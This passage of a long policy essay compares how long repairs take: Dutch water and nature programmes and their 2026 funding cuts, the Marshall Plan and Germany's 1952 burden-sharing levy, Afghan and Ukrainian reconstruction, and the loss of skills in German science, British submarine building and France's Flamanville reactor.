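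The Dutch government was already behind on its measures to reduce freshwater shortages. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) examined the measures for 2015–2021. Nearly three quarters ran late, and those for the main rivers and lakes were delayed by three years on average. The total cost was €513 million, 40% over budget. These measures were expected to be the easy ones because many had already been planned. Measures tended to stay on schedule where the minister shared the cost and regional authorities were involved early, so the auditors recommended permanent co-financing.

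Six weeks later, on 16 October, the minister, Vincent Karremans, did the opposite and cut funding for water quality and drought. He argued that these were mostly regional projects which the water boards should now handle themselves, according to Dagblad010's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten* (2026). The cuts were part of a wider reshuffle of the Delta Fund and the larger fund for roads and railways. Darroch's *Major infrastructure projects shelved to clear €18bn for repairs* (2026) reports that the government shelved 29 transport and waterway projects to spend €18 billion over 15 years on overdue maintenance. The two funds together are still €65 billion short for the period to 2040.

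Karremans also ended the main national programme for restoring nature in rivers and coastal waters. It had aimed to create tens of thousands of hectares of new habitat. From 2033, the €567 million intended for it will go to bridges and locks instead (Eikelboom, 2026, *Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur*).

Düvel and Schmidt used decaying roads and bridges as an example of a problem that a late burst of spending can fix. The Dutch government is now paying for such a burst, partly with money from ecological restoration, which can't be rushed in the same way. Neglecting one kind of repair can therefore delay another. Karremans says the paused infrastructure projects will resume because they are still needed. They are, but continuing need does not guarantee that a repair gets finished, since the Chesapeake Bay still needs to be cleaned up, as it did in 1983.

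### What the successful parts had in common

With only two programmes, a simple comparison of the countries does little to distinguish between at least five plausible explanations. It is more useful to compare the tasks each country has succeeded at with those it has struggled with, because many conditions are the same within a country.

The memory of the 1953 flood clearly helped start the Delta Works, and Chesapeake Bay has had no comparable sudden disaster. But memory alone does not seem to be enough. The cuts to drought funding came within weeks of one of the worst droughts in Dutch history. Memory also cannot explain why governments were still building in the 1990s, when many voters were too young to remember the flood. More likely, the shock lasted long enough for parliament to write the project into law with the Delta Act, five years after the flood, and the law then kept the project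 going as memories faded.

Whether anyone can compel the polluter or builder to act matters more than the number of governments involved. American sewage works met their targets under the same divided system in which farms fell behind, and Dutch river and lake measures ran late even though the national government manages those waters itself. A single national government does make it easier to impose costs on one region for the benefit of another, as the dispute with Pennsylvania suggests.

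Today's ring-fenced Delta Fund began only in 2013, so it cannot explain the Delta Works. Its recent record in holding governments to their spending commitments is mixed. It gives contractors and water boards a budget to plan around, and work on the dikes has sped up enough to use all the available money. But the government has withheld the fund's inflation adjustment, which reduces what the fund can buy without an announced cut, and has moved about €225 million from 2027 into 2026, according to budget papers sent to the Tweede Kamer.

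Ministers have little room to move money between tasks, according to a 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, because contracts already commit much of it or the law requires the work. The restoration money for 2033 and later was easier to take, presumably because the government had not yet signed the contracts. A fund therefore protects a long repair best when its managers sign long contracts early, even though this reduces the flexibility that Teodoro and colleagues value. European law may still save part of the restoration work, since Karremans still wants to meet the EU's rules on water and nature, and his ministry is working out which investments they require.

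Visible milestones probably helped too. Each Delta dam protected the land behind it as soon as it closed, and many carried roads to islands that had been reachable only by ferry. Ministers could inaugurate a new dam every few years. In the Chesapeake, a governor who pays farmers to plant trees along a stream may wait ten years for cleaner water, and a wet spring can hide the improvement.

The Dutch cannot stop storms or the rising sea, but a barrier works whatever has raised the water, and a few thousand engineers and builders could construct the Delta Works. The Chesapeake's pollution comes largely from its own region, which gives the Americans more control over the cause, but cleaning the bay requires tens of thousands of farmers to change how they work and keep to the change every season. Sewage works are easier to regulate because there are only a few hundred large ones and an inspector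 can check each pipe. My ranking of the conditions would be hard to prove from two cases, but enforceable duties on a small number of actors went with success in both countries, and no other condition did so as consistently.

### Protection is easier to defend than repair

The Dutch record is long, but it is weaker evidence about repair than its length suggests. The Delta Works mainly prevented future losses, and the people who paid for them included those whose lives depended on them. If a government abandons a half-built sea defence, its voters remain in danger, and the next storm may show them the consequences while that government is still in office. If it abandons a half-finished ecological repair, people are usually left with a loss they have already learned to live with.

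The choices made in October 2026 fit this difference. The reshuffle that ended the restoration programme also allows work on the pumping station at IJmuiden, which needs a €2.3 billion upgrade and drains an area where four million people live. Both tasks came under one minister, in a country with a long tradition of water management, in a year when the commissioner had asked for more money for both safety and fresh water. The minister may have chosen correctly, since a failed pumping station could flood homes. But a repair that has to compete with safety whenever money runs short will keep losing funding, even under a government that plans 14 years ahead.

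The Delta Works also caused some damage. The dam that closed the Grevelingen inlet in 1971 turned it into a lake whose deeper water is low in oxygen, much like parts of Chesapeake Bay. The Dutch state has spent years studying ways to let the tide back in, but the work has not begun.

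## Reconstruction after war: West Germany and Afghanistan

The Dutch had a working state throughout construction of the Delta Works, but war can ruin the state itself, including the courts, tax offices and schools that other long repairs rely on. West Germany had these institutions working again by about 1950. The United States spent twenty years trying to build them in Afghanistan, where they collapsed in August 2021. Congress helped fund both efforts, approving the money one year at a time, so short-term funding cannot fully explain the difference.

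### Four years of American aid

In 1947, industry in the American, British and French zones of Germany produced 34% of what it had made in 1938. Bomb damage caused part of the drop. Price controls from the Nazi period were also still in force and money bought little, so factories bartered or hoarded their goods.

Congress created the European Recovery Program, better known as the Marshall Plan, in April 1948 and set it to end in June 1952. It gave sixteen countries and western Germany about $13 billion, or about $135 billion in today's dollars (The Washington Times, 2026). About $1.4 billion of the $13 billion went to West Germany.

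The Marshall Plan had a four-year term, but Congress appropriated the money annually, so administrators had to keep returning with evidence of progress. The plan continued through one presidential election and two congressional ones. It ended slightly early because the Korean War shifted American aid towards rearmament, and the agency in charge closed at the end of 1951. Still, the fixed term let legislators support the plan without committing the country to paying for Europe indefinitely.

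In return for the aid, each recipient promised to stabilise its currency, work towards a balanced budget and lower its trade barriers. Washington also had some control over how governments spent the proceeds from aid goods. When the United States paid for a shipload of cotton, for instance, a German mill bought the cotton with marks. The marks went into a special account, and the authorities could spend them only with American approval.

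J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1993, in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program*, that these conditions mattered more than the money. Aid came to 2 to 3% of the recipients' national income a year. Suppose a country received 2.5% of its income in aid for four years, invested all of it, and earned a return of 15%. Its annual income would then be about 1.5% higher, far too little to explain the growth that followed.

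De Long and Eichengreen argue that the bigger danger was political deadlock. Workers, employers and farmers each wanted a larger share of a shrunken national income, and a government that tried to satisfy them all would have ended up printing money and controlling prices. Aid left more to share out, which made compromise less painful, and the special accounts gave the United States leverage over budgets. Governments therefore freed prices and trade sooner than they otherwise would have. De Long and Eichengreen contrast this with Argentina, which was rich in 1945 but kept heavy controls and fell behind.

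According to Crafts (2011), early accounts treated the Marshall Plan as a massive success, until Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the aid had little direct effect on growth and that the United States could not rebuild Europe to its own design. Eichengreen and his co-authors were partly answering Milward. Others think the goods themselves mattered, because imported raw materials got West German factories running again. According to *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, a survey of this research, such effects were probably temporary, and even their size is in doubt.

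The argument that the Marshall Plan worked through the conditions attached to its aid is weaker for West Germany than for some of its neighbours. The occupying powers replaced the currency in June 1948, when the plan had barely begun, and the German economics director Ludwig Erhard lifted most price controls at the same time. West Germany would probably have had both reforms without the plan, though they might not have lasted if imports had run short.

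If De Long and Eichengreen are even partly right, the Marshall Plan could end after four years because its main effects no longer needed American money. A sound currency and open trade stay in place unless somebody changes them, much like the ban on CFCs. The special accounts also outlived the plan. West Germany turned its account into a revolving fund, which still lends to businesses through KfW, the state development bank.

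### Thirty years of instalments

The war's losses also fell very unevenly on Germans. In 1950 about eight million refugees and expellees from farther east were living in West Germany, roughly one resident in six. Many of them had lost everything, as had millions of people whose homes had been bombed, while other Germans still owned an undamaged house or factory.

Parliament responded with the Equalisation of Burdens Act (*Lastenausgleichsgesetz*) of 14 August 1952. It imposed a levy of 50% on the net property that people and companies had held on 21 June 1948, the day after the currency reform, with allowances for small owners. They could pay in quarterly instalments until 1979. An owner with 40,000 marks of taxable property owed 20,000, or about 670 marks a year over thirty years before interest. Most owners could pay this out of income, since it came to 1.7% of the property's value each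 year. If the full levy had been due at once, many would have had to sell their property when few people could afford to buy it.

The German parliament's research service lists two further levies, on the gains people made when the currency reform wiped out most of their mortgages and business debts (Wissenschaftliche Dienste, 2023). The money from all three levies went into a separate Equalisation Fund. The fund paid pensions and compensation and made loans to build homes or businesses, according to Virtuelles Migrationsmuseum's *Equalisation of Burdens payment*. Small losses received fairly full compensation and large ones only a fraction.

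Between the passage of the act and the last regular instalment, West Germany held seven federal elections and had five chancellors. In 1969 the Social Democrats took over the chancellorship from the Christian Democrats, who had held it since the state was founded. If the levy had had a 0.86 probability of surviving each election, the average for American agencies over a four-year term, its chance of surviving all seven would have been about 35%. The levy ended on schedule after thirty years, whereas Chesapeake Bay's governors have missed deadlines half as long.

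The form of the levy helps explain this. Parliament decided in 1952 what each owner owed, so later governments were collecting a debt and did not have to propose a new tax. Lewis had suggested that detailed statutes might bind successors better than merely creating an agency, and this one was extremely detailed. The committee's version of the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über den Lastenausgleich* (1952), had some 400 clauses, 238 of them about the levies. The Federal Fiscal Court also supported the levy, holding in a 1963 ruling that appears in Haufe's *Steuerliche Förderungsgesetze* that it was not an expropriation and did not hollow out the right to property.

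The burden also became lighter every year, whereas the work in the Chesapeake keeps growing. The levy's instalments were fixed in marks, and by 1979 prices had more than doubled and real incomes had more than tripled, so an instalment took less than a sixth of the share of income it had taken at the start. Because the levy was based on wealth in 1948, investing less or building up a business in the 1950s did not change what anyone owed.

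But the law also had the support of millions of people. The expellees had their own party, which joined the cabinet in 1953, and a chancellor who stopped the payments would have angered perhaps a sixth of the electorate. This support may have mattered as much as anything in the statute. A single case is not enough to separate the two explanations, and they may not be independent, since a law that promises money to millions of named people gives them a reason to defend it.

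The settlement needed repeated action by parliament, which amended the act about thirty times, usually to add or raise benefits. General taxation had to cover much of the cost. Payments continued long after the levy ended, and the government wound up the fund only at the end of 2004. Politicians were mostly deciding how much more to pay, whereas supporters of an environmental programme that returns to parliament each year usually have to argue against cuts.

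The 1952 equalisation of burdens seems to have been hard to repeat. After reunification in 1990, President Richard von Weizsäcker raised the idea of a second one, which would have used private wealth to help the former East Germany. No government adopted it, and a surcharge on income tax covered part of the cost instead. By 1990 most western owners thought they had earned their property, whereas owners in 1952 could see that they had been lucky and that they owed modest sums compared with what their neighbours had lost.

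The law shared out a loss without undoing it, and money could replace a lost workshop better than a family's village in Silesia. The law is good evidence that a democracy can keep paying for thirty years, but weaker evidence that it can keep doing something difficult for that long, because collecting a fixed debt from known owners is among the easier things a state with a working tax office can do.

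### What Germans did not have to rebuild

West Germany had tax offices, and its local administrations kept working through the occupation. Courts reopened with trained judges, and the social insurance system, which dated from the 1880s, survived the collapse of the regime. Nearly all adults could read. Skilled workers and engineers were plentiful, even though the Nazis had driven out many of the country's best scientists. Economic historians estimate that, despite the bombing, industry in the western zones had more usable machinery in 1945 than in the mid-1930s.

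The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* (2011) attributes the smooth recovery of most of Europe and Japan to their long institutional history and high levels of physical and human capital. It adds that they had fought an external war, whereas most of today's fragile states have suffered violence among their own citizens.

It probably also helped that the interruption was short. The Nazis had ruled for twelve years, well under a generation. Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne from 1917 until the Nazis removed him in 1933. Thousands of officials, judges and trade unionists also remembered how a constitutional state worked because they had worked in one. This partly supports the generational test, at least for institutions, since people who still know how an institution works can restart it without being taught.

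West Germany's administration recovered quickly partly because a 1951 law allowed many civil servants who had served the Nazi regime to return to public employment. This continuity was morally troubling, but if the state had excluded those officials, it would have had to train far more new ones and would probably have taken longer to rebuild.

Afghanistan had been at war for 23 years when the Taliban fell in November 2001, so an official who was 40 when it began was 63. Ryan Crocker, who opened the American embassy in early 2002, recalled that the interim president had no army, police or civil service to work with, according to SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021). Only 21% of eligible children were in primary school. As late as 2005, 64% of Afghan men and boys and 82% of women and girls could not read.

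### Twenty one-year efforts

Congress appropriated $144.7 billion for Afghan reconstruction from 2002 to mid-2021, and later aid brought the total to $148.2 billion, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). Almost $90 billion went to the Afghan army and police. SIGAR, a watchdog that Congress created in 2008 and closed in January 2026, identified between $26.0 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse, just under a fifth of the total. The true figure is probably higher, since auditors find only some of it, but most of the money appears to have paid for what officials intended.

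The effort in Afghanistan was not short of money by historical standards either. West Germany received Marshall aid worth roughly $300 per resident in today's dollars, and other American aid perhaps doubled that. Reconstruction spending in Afghanistan was nearly $5,000 per resident, based on an average population of about 30 million, or close to $2,000 excluding spending on the security forces.

It is harder to judge whether reconstruction in Afghanistan had enough time. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for the effort, wrote in 2021 that it could be described as "20 one-year reconstruction efforts, rather than one 20-year effort". Officials kept underestimating how long it would take to build institutions, and they set deadlines to suit politics in Washington. Yearly appropriations ranged from about $1 billion to almost $17 billion. A surge of troops and money between 2009 and 2011 was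 supposed to produce results in about eighteen months, and the United States then began a decade of gradual withdrawal.

These deadlines put agencies under pressure to spend their budgets quickly, and their superiors judged them by projects completed and dollars spent, seldom by whether anyone still used a building five years later. American officials sent most of the money around Afghan ministries because the ministries were slow and often corrupt. This got roads and clinics built sooner, but it also meant that the Afghan officials who would have to maintain them did not learn to manage such projects. The Marshall Plan had worked largely through European governments, which already knew how to run a railway or a ministry.

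The Americans also struggled to retain what they had learned. Sopko (2020), then the inspector general, told Congress that most military, embassy and civilian staff left Afghanistan after a year or less. Their replacements knew little about what had already been tried. If a newcomer needed four months to learn the job, a third of all staff time would go on learning with one-year postings, compared with a twelfth with four-year postings. The real loss was probably greater, because new staff also had to build trust with Afghan colleagues from scratch each year.

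Yet political support for the programme lasted through five American presidential elections and four presidents, from both parties. The average federal agency has less than an even chance of surviving that long. In the interruption formula, nearly every year counts as a working year, but each year added little because so much of the work repeated or undid earlier work. A repair can therefore be renewed every time and still lack continuity, if each government renews it for only twelve months.

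The war in Afghanistan continued throughout reconstruction, which makes the comparison with West Germany unfair in one important respect. SIGAR called the absence of violence a critical precondition for everything American officials were attempting. Fighting closed polling stations and made it hard to run a business. Longer postings and steadier budgets would have helped, but they probably could not have made up for the continued fighting.

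### After August 2021

The Afghan government fell on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left. The army and police, which had cost almost $90 billion, collapsed within weeks, along with the elected parliament and the constitution. The United States left behind billions of dollars' worth of military equipment and buildings.

Some gains were more durable. That same month SIGAR listed lower child mortality, higher income per head and wider literacy as improvements over the two decades. Its final report concluded that efforts to improve economic and social conditions had failed to have a lasting impact, which seems too sweeping. A woman who learned to read in 2005 can still read, and a child who survived because of a clinic is now an adult. Skills lasted better than organisations, which needed foreign-funded salaries and foreign mechanics to keep going.

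But the Taliban have stopped women from passing on many of those skills. They barred girls from school after the sixth grade, then women from universities, and in December 2024 from medical training. Midwives and doctors who qualified earlier can work where the Taliban permit it, but no new women are replacing them. The country has therefore already lost part of its capacity in women's medicine, although the effects will spread over decades as the present staff retire. A girl who was 12 in August 2021 would be 26 if schools reopened to girls in 2035.

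The Department of Defense (2026) reported that international humanitarian aid to Afghanistan has also shrunk, from $3.27 billion in 2022 to $994.8 million in 2025, and that the United States has ended its own humanitarian funding there. No government has a plan to restore what Afghans lost in 2021, so the loss is practically irreversible for now, however long restoration would technically take.

### How fast institutions can improve

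The most widely used benchmark for that restoration time comes from the World Bank's 2011 report, which estimates that even the fastest countries need 15 to 30 years to bring their institutions from the level of a fragile state, such as Haiti, to that of a working one, such as Ghana. The figures come from *Fragile States*, a background paper by Pritchett and de Weijer (2010). The table converts three of them into four-year terms and adds the chance that a repair of that length survives if the probability of renewal each term is 0.9.

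| Goal | Years at the average pace of the 20 fastest improvers | Four-year terms | Chance of surviving | Years at the pace of the fastest country over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 5 | 59% | 12 |
| Control of corruption | 27 | about 7 | 48% | 16 |
| Rule of law | 41 | about 10 | 35% | 17 |

A capable civil service would therefore take a little less than a generation, control of corruption about one, and the rule of law about one and a half. The World Bank describes the figures as the time that the fastest reformers of the twentieth century took. In fact no country took these times. Pritchett and de Weijer calculated them by dividing a distance by a speed:

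years = (threshold score − starting score) / yearly improvement

For bureaucratic quality they used the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial rating that scores countries from 0 to 4. The average fragile state scored 1, and they set the threshold for good-enough government at 2.5, about the level of Kenya or Malawi. Guyana climbed from 0 to 3 between 1985 and 2009, or 0.125 points a year. At that rate, the average fragile state would reach the threshold in 12 years. The twenty fastest improvers averaged about 0.075 points a year, and at that rate it would take 20 years.

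The estimate of 41 years for the rule of law is much less reliable than the one for bureaucratic quality, which is at least based on data covering a period as long as the estimate itself. For the rule of law, Pritchett and de Weijer used the World Bank's governance indicators and had only twelve years of data, from 1996 to 2008. Fragile states averaged −1.22, which is 1.72 points below the threshold of 0.5. Covering that distance in 41 years implies a speed of about 0.042 points a year, so the fastest twenty countries improved by an average of half a point over the twelve years. That is less than a third of the distance, and the estimate extrapolates the rest.

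These indicators also measure how a country compares with others, because their compilers rescaled the scores each year to keep the world average near zero. A country could improve its courts and still get the same score if others improved as much. This largely explains the most alarming numbers in the background paper, such as the estimate that controlling corruption would take 4,168 years at the pace of an average non-fragile developing country. Savoia and Sen, who reviewed measures of state capacity, think such indexes are useful but warn that the data cover short periods. They also find that developing countries have made real administrative and legal progress since the early 1990s.

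Other choices push the estimates in both directions. Picking the twenty fastest countries in hindsight includes some whose scores rose through luck or a rater's change of mind, so most governments should expect to take longer. The fastest group can also include countries recovering from disaster. Iraq's score for regulatory quality rose from −2.94 to −1.09, faster than any other country's, and was still very bad. But for a country trying to regain institutions it recently had, such a rebound may be a better guide than the slow process of building new ones.

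The estimates are too crude for a government to use in choosing between a 20-year plan and a 30-year one, but they are good enough to rule out the three to five years that, according to the World Bank, national leaders and donors typically allow. Even the fastest countries would need at least a decade, and most would need longer. By this standard, the United States stayed in Afghanistan just long enough to have built a passable civil service if everything had gone exceptionally well, but only half as long as it would have taken to establish the rule of law.

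### Whether patience would have been enough

Pritchett and de Weijer also explain how an effort can last for decades and produce little. Creating an organisation that looks like a police force, with ranks, uniforms and an organisation chart, is much easier than creating one that enforces the law. They call this imitation *isomorphic mimicry*, a term from biology, where a harmless fly may gain protection by looking like a bee. If donors reward appearance, officials have little reason to make the organisation work. Donors may then ask the new organisation to do more than it can, which they call *premature load-bearing*, by analogy with an athlete who runs on an injured leg. The resulting failure can destroy what little ability the organisation had developed.

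American trainers gave the Afghan security forces advanced weapon systems that they could not maintain, and the forces had to fight a war while still being formed. More time would not have helped unless somebody had also checked whether the soldiers could fight without American support.

Short horizons also did damage by changing what Afghans expected. The World Bank imagines a villager deciding whether to tell the authorities about the Taliban. If he expects his neighbours to stay silent, he will think the authorities are likely to lose control, and he would be foolish to help them even if he dislikes the Taliban. An announced withdrawal gives every villager the same reason to stay silent. Afghans who backed an effort that then ended could lose their lives, whereas voters elsewhere who back a short-lived policy lose only some tax money.

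SIGAR's two reports differ in emphasis on whether the effort could have succeeded. The 2021 report criticises timelines, staffing and strategy, and recommends preparing better for the next mission. The final report warns against assuming that better technique can make up for a flawed premise. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that no strategy or amount of money might ever have achieved the goals. They were speaking after the collapse, when it was convenient to believe that nobody could have done better, so their testimony should count for less than a similar judgement made in 2005. But their view fits the benchmark, and it fits the fact that American officials were often trying to create abilities Afghanistan had never had.

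If those officials are right, a stronger commitment device would have made things worse by forcing the United States to spend more on a repair that could not succeed. West Germany's thirty-year levy worked because the country could already value houses, collect quarterly payments and hear appeals. Afghanistan in 2002 had no office competent to administer such a law. An estimate of restoration time should therefore start from which institutions still work. Where almost none do, it makes more sense to commit to supporting a few modest institutions for a long time than to building a whole state by a fixed date.

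### Ukraine's ten years

Ukraine resembles West Germany more than Afghanistan in this respect. It has faced an external war, its population is literate, and its ministries, banks and railways kept working after Russia invaded in February 2022. But more than five million Ukrainians have gone abroad as refugees, a loss that rebuilding money cannot easily reverse.

In February 2026 the World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the United Nations published their fifth damage assessment, covering the war up to the end of 2025. They put direct damage at over $195 billion and the cost of recovery and reconstruction at almost $588 billion over ten years, nearly three times Ukraine's annual output. Ten years is two Ukrainian presidential terms, and most of the foreign governments that would have to help pay will face at least two elections in that time. The European Union's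 main support programme, worth €50 billion, runs for only four years, from 2024 to 2027, the same length as the Marshall Plan's original term.

The ten years are an assumption for adding up costs, not a forecast of when the work will be finished. The assessment's February 2023 edition estimated $411 billion over ten years, and each later edition has restarted the ten years with a larger total. Between the fourth and fifth editions, the estimate rose by $64 billion in one year, from $524 billion to $588 billion. A tenth of the latest total is $59 billion. If destruction and rising prices continued to add $64 billion a year, donors who paid that tenth every year would not reduce what remained.

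## Rebuilding lost expertise: science, submarines and reactors

Ukraine's universities have lost both buildings and people. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists have published about 10% fewer papers since the invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of the top universities have been physically damaged. An earlier war gives some idea of which kind of loss takes longer to repair.

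### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics and political opponents from German universities, and from 1938 from Austrian ones. About one in seven physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts. Göttingen lost Max Born, James Franck and Emmy Noether, among others, while some departments lost nobody. A few years later, Allied bombs destroyed some science buildings and missed others.

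In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these two shocks to compare the value of people and buildings. Good departments normally attract both good scientists and good equipment, so it is hard to tell which produces the research. But the Nazis chose their victims by ancestry and politics, and bomber crews aimed at cities and factories, so neither loss depended much on how well a department was doing. Waldinger followed the departments' publications from the 1920s to 1980.

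Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ). If the effects grow in proportion to the loss and output follows a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 31st after losing a quarter of its scientists, and to the 45th after losing a quarter of its buildings.

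The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, 16 years after the war. By 1970 they were slightly ahead, probably because they had replaced old equipment with new. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, 47 years after the first dismissals. That is about twelve four-year terms and more than one and a half generations.

Almost everyone working in those departments in 1980 had been a child in 1933 or not yet born, so each generation of staff must have passed the damage on to the next. Waldinger traces this to hiring. Leading scientists attract other good scientists and help choose new professors. Departments that had lost their best people appointed weaker scientists, who then helped choose their own successors, so a ministry could not have detected the damage by counting filled posts.

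The comparison is a little skewed because governments paid to rebuild the laboratories but made much less effort to bring back the scientists. Some equipment is also harder to replace than a bombed building. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of laboratory fires, floods and explosions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and lasting drop in output. Its users often spend years adjusting such equipment, so some of their knowledge is lost with it.

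### Eight years between submarines

In the three decades after its first nuclear-powered submarine, HMS Dreadnought, Britain built 26 of them, all but three at a shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness, north-west England. Orders dried up after the Cold War. The yard laid the keel of the last Vanguard-class submarine in February 1993 and that of HMS Astute, the first of the next class, in January 2001. Its workforce shrank from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers, according to a 2011 study by RAND, an American research organisation, for the British Ministry of Defence.

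The ministry was losing expertise too. It had kept about 50 people at the yard to oversee the Vanguard class, but cut the number to four for the Astute. In March 1997 it signed a £2.4 billion contract for three submarines with GEC Marconi, a company that had never designed one. Very little of the design was complete, but an election was close, and fear that a new government might cancel the programme led to a push to sign. The programme survived the change of government, but the contract's terms soon proved unrealistic. The rival bidder, which had owned the Barrow yard, had asked for more money, partly because its suppliers had not made submarine equipment for years.

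Nobody set a time for restoring Britain's submarine skills, because neither side realised how much it had lost. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. RAND found that Barrow's craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail and relied on experience to work out how to build from them. Much of the yard's method had therefore never been written down. The yard was also weak at testing, because it had not tested the first submarine of a new class for almost 17 years. Three months after the Astute's launch in 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged two turbine generators.

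In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing and building submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest over a secure data link from the United States. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways to assemble a hull. One of them eventually became the project's director.

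By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. The navy commissioned it in August 2010, after thirteen years and four general elections.

Lost skill was only one reason for the programme's problems. New design software raised costs, though the ministry had expected it to save money. The contract paid the yard partly by how much pipe and cable it installed, so workers put them in before the design was ready and later had to rip some out. Electric Boat's contribution suggests that a lack of expertise was a constraint, but the ministry also renegotiated the contract in 2003 and began sending more staff to Barrow, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

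### Flamanville: 54 months that became 17 years

In May 2006 the French electricity company EDF decided to build one of the first European Pressurised Reactors (EPRs) at Flamanville in Normandy. The EPR was a large new design with extra safety systems. EDF expected the reactor to cost €3.3 billion and take 54 months to build. Workers poured the first concrete in December 2007, and the reactor was due to enter service in June 2012. EDF connected it to the grid in December 2024, four presidential elections after the decision to build it. EDF (2025) reported that it first reached full power on 14 December 2025.

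The trade publication Industrial Info puts the final cost at nearly €23.7 billion, including interest. That is seven times the first estimate, but the estimate left out interest. EDF's last figure for construction alone, €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, is four times the first estimate. The reactor was due to shut down again in September 2026 for its first full inspection and a new reactor vessel lid, which would take almost a year, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

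EDF had asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong. In *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*, Folz (2019) described a general loss of skills. EDF had started work on its previous reactor in 1991, 16 years before it started Flamanville. Politics was partly to blame for the gap. In 1999 EDF sought approval to build an EPR, but the government elected two years earlier was wary of nuclear power and did not agree. France also had more generating capacity than it needed, so there was little commercial reason to build.

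By 2007 many specialists had retired, and others had not used their skills for years. EDF's design offices issued specifications that nobody could meet. There were too few qualified welders, and inspectors had become less reliable. They passed the welds on the main crane's support brackets, but these welds later turned out to have many defects, and replacing the brackets took more than a year. Bad welding is much more expensive when inspectors can't recognise it, because other work has been built on top of it by the time anyone finds it.

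The old lid had similar problems. A factory forged its steel in 2006. In 2010 the manufacturer found defects in 80% of the welds that attached fittings to the lid, and in 2014 tests found too much carbon in parts of the steel. The nuclear regulator accepted the lid only for temporary use, so EDF has to replace it on a nearly new reactor.

Other official reviews also treat lost skill as a cause, but not the only one. A Sénat report, *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, attributes the welding defects partly to a loss of industrial skill. *La filière EPR*, by the national audit court (Cour des comptes), calls the project an operational failure. After the Folz report, the finance minister gave EDF a month to produce a plan for dealing with problems such as skills shortages, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*.

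### How much lost skill explains

Folz reproduces EDF's breakdown of the overrun, based on the cost estimate in force until July 2018. The last column combines his figures for contracts and engineering, which together rose by about €7.2 billion. The amounts are in euros of different years, so the shares are approximate.

| Cause of extra cost | Contracts | Engineering | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
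| More materials and work than planned | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| New regulations | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems | 38% | 9% | 31% |

The table has no separate row for lost skill. Lost skill had little to do with the regulations or with the size of the reactor, which needed 1.8 times as much concrete as the previous French model. It may have contributed to the poor estimates, but EDF had its own records to consult. Its last reactor had taken 98 months from first concrete to fuel loading, so its estimate of 54 months looks more like wishful thinking than ignorance. Delay and mishaps account for about 53% of the overrun, which is therefore a rough upper limit for the effect of lost skill.

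Poor preparation and management also account for some of that 53%. EDF began building when it had barely started the detailed design, and then made about 4,500 changes. The project had no full-time director until 2015. An experienced company might have avoided both mistakes, although such companies also start too early when they are in a hurry.

Comparing reactors of the same design helps separate these causes. China was building two EPRs at Taishan at the same time, and the United States and China both built the AP1000, a new reactor from the American company Westinghouse. China had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years, while western Europe and the United States had not. The table shows the years from first concrete to commercial operation, or to grid connection for Flamanville.

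| Reactor | Design | Country | First concrete | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taishan 1 | EPR | China | 2009 | 9.2 |
| Flamanville 3 | EPR | France | 2007 | 17.0 |
| Olkiluoto 3 | EPR | Finland | 2005 | 17.5 |
| Sanmen 1 | AP1000 | China | 2009 | 9.4 |
| Vogtle 3 | AP1000 | United States | 2013 | 10.4 |

Even experienced Chinese builders took more than twice the 52 months they had announced for Taishan, so a new design and an unrealistic schedule can by themselves make construction take twice as long as planned. Lost skill and French management could explain at most the other eight years at Flamanville. The Finnish EPR took about as long as Flamanville, although a different company ordered it under a different kind of contract. This suggests that EDF's management mattered less, and that the lack of recent practice among Europe's nuclear suppliers, which affected both projects,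 mattered more.

But Taishan had other advantages. Folz points out that its builders learned from the earlier European sites, had plenty of space and could borrow parts from the second reactor to keep work moving on the first. The managers worked on site and stayed for the whole project. Folz still considers China's steady construction programme important, as it had maintained a growing supply of qualified welders.

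The Vogtle project in Georgia is hard to explain by lost skill alone. The last reactor that an American company had started and later completed was begun in the late 1970s. That gap was much longer than the one in France, yet Vogtle 3 took only about a year longer to build than China's Sanmen 1. The owners had expected to finish Vogtle 3 and 4 in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. They finished in 2023 and 2024, at a cost of about $35 billion. The Americans may have made up for inexperience with money and extra labour, and they could also learn from the Chinese reactors, which had been started four years earlier.

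Management also failed at Vogtle. Westinghouse began construction with an incomplete design, a factory in Louisiana delivered faulty modules, and in 2017 Westinghouse went bankrupt. That year the owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending about $9 billion. Georgia's elected utility regulators voted to continue building Vogtle. In 2025 voters replaced two of them after a campaign dominated by electricity bills, which Vogtle had helped to raise.

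### Why skill disappears when the work stops

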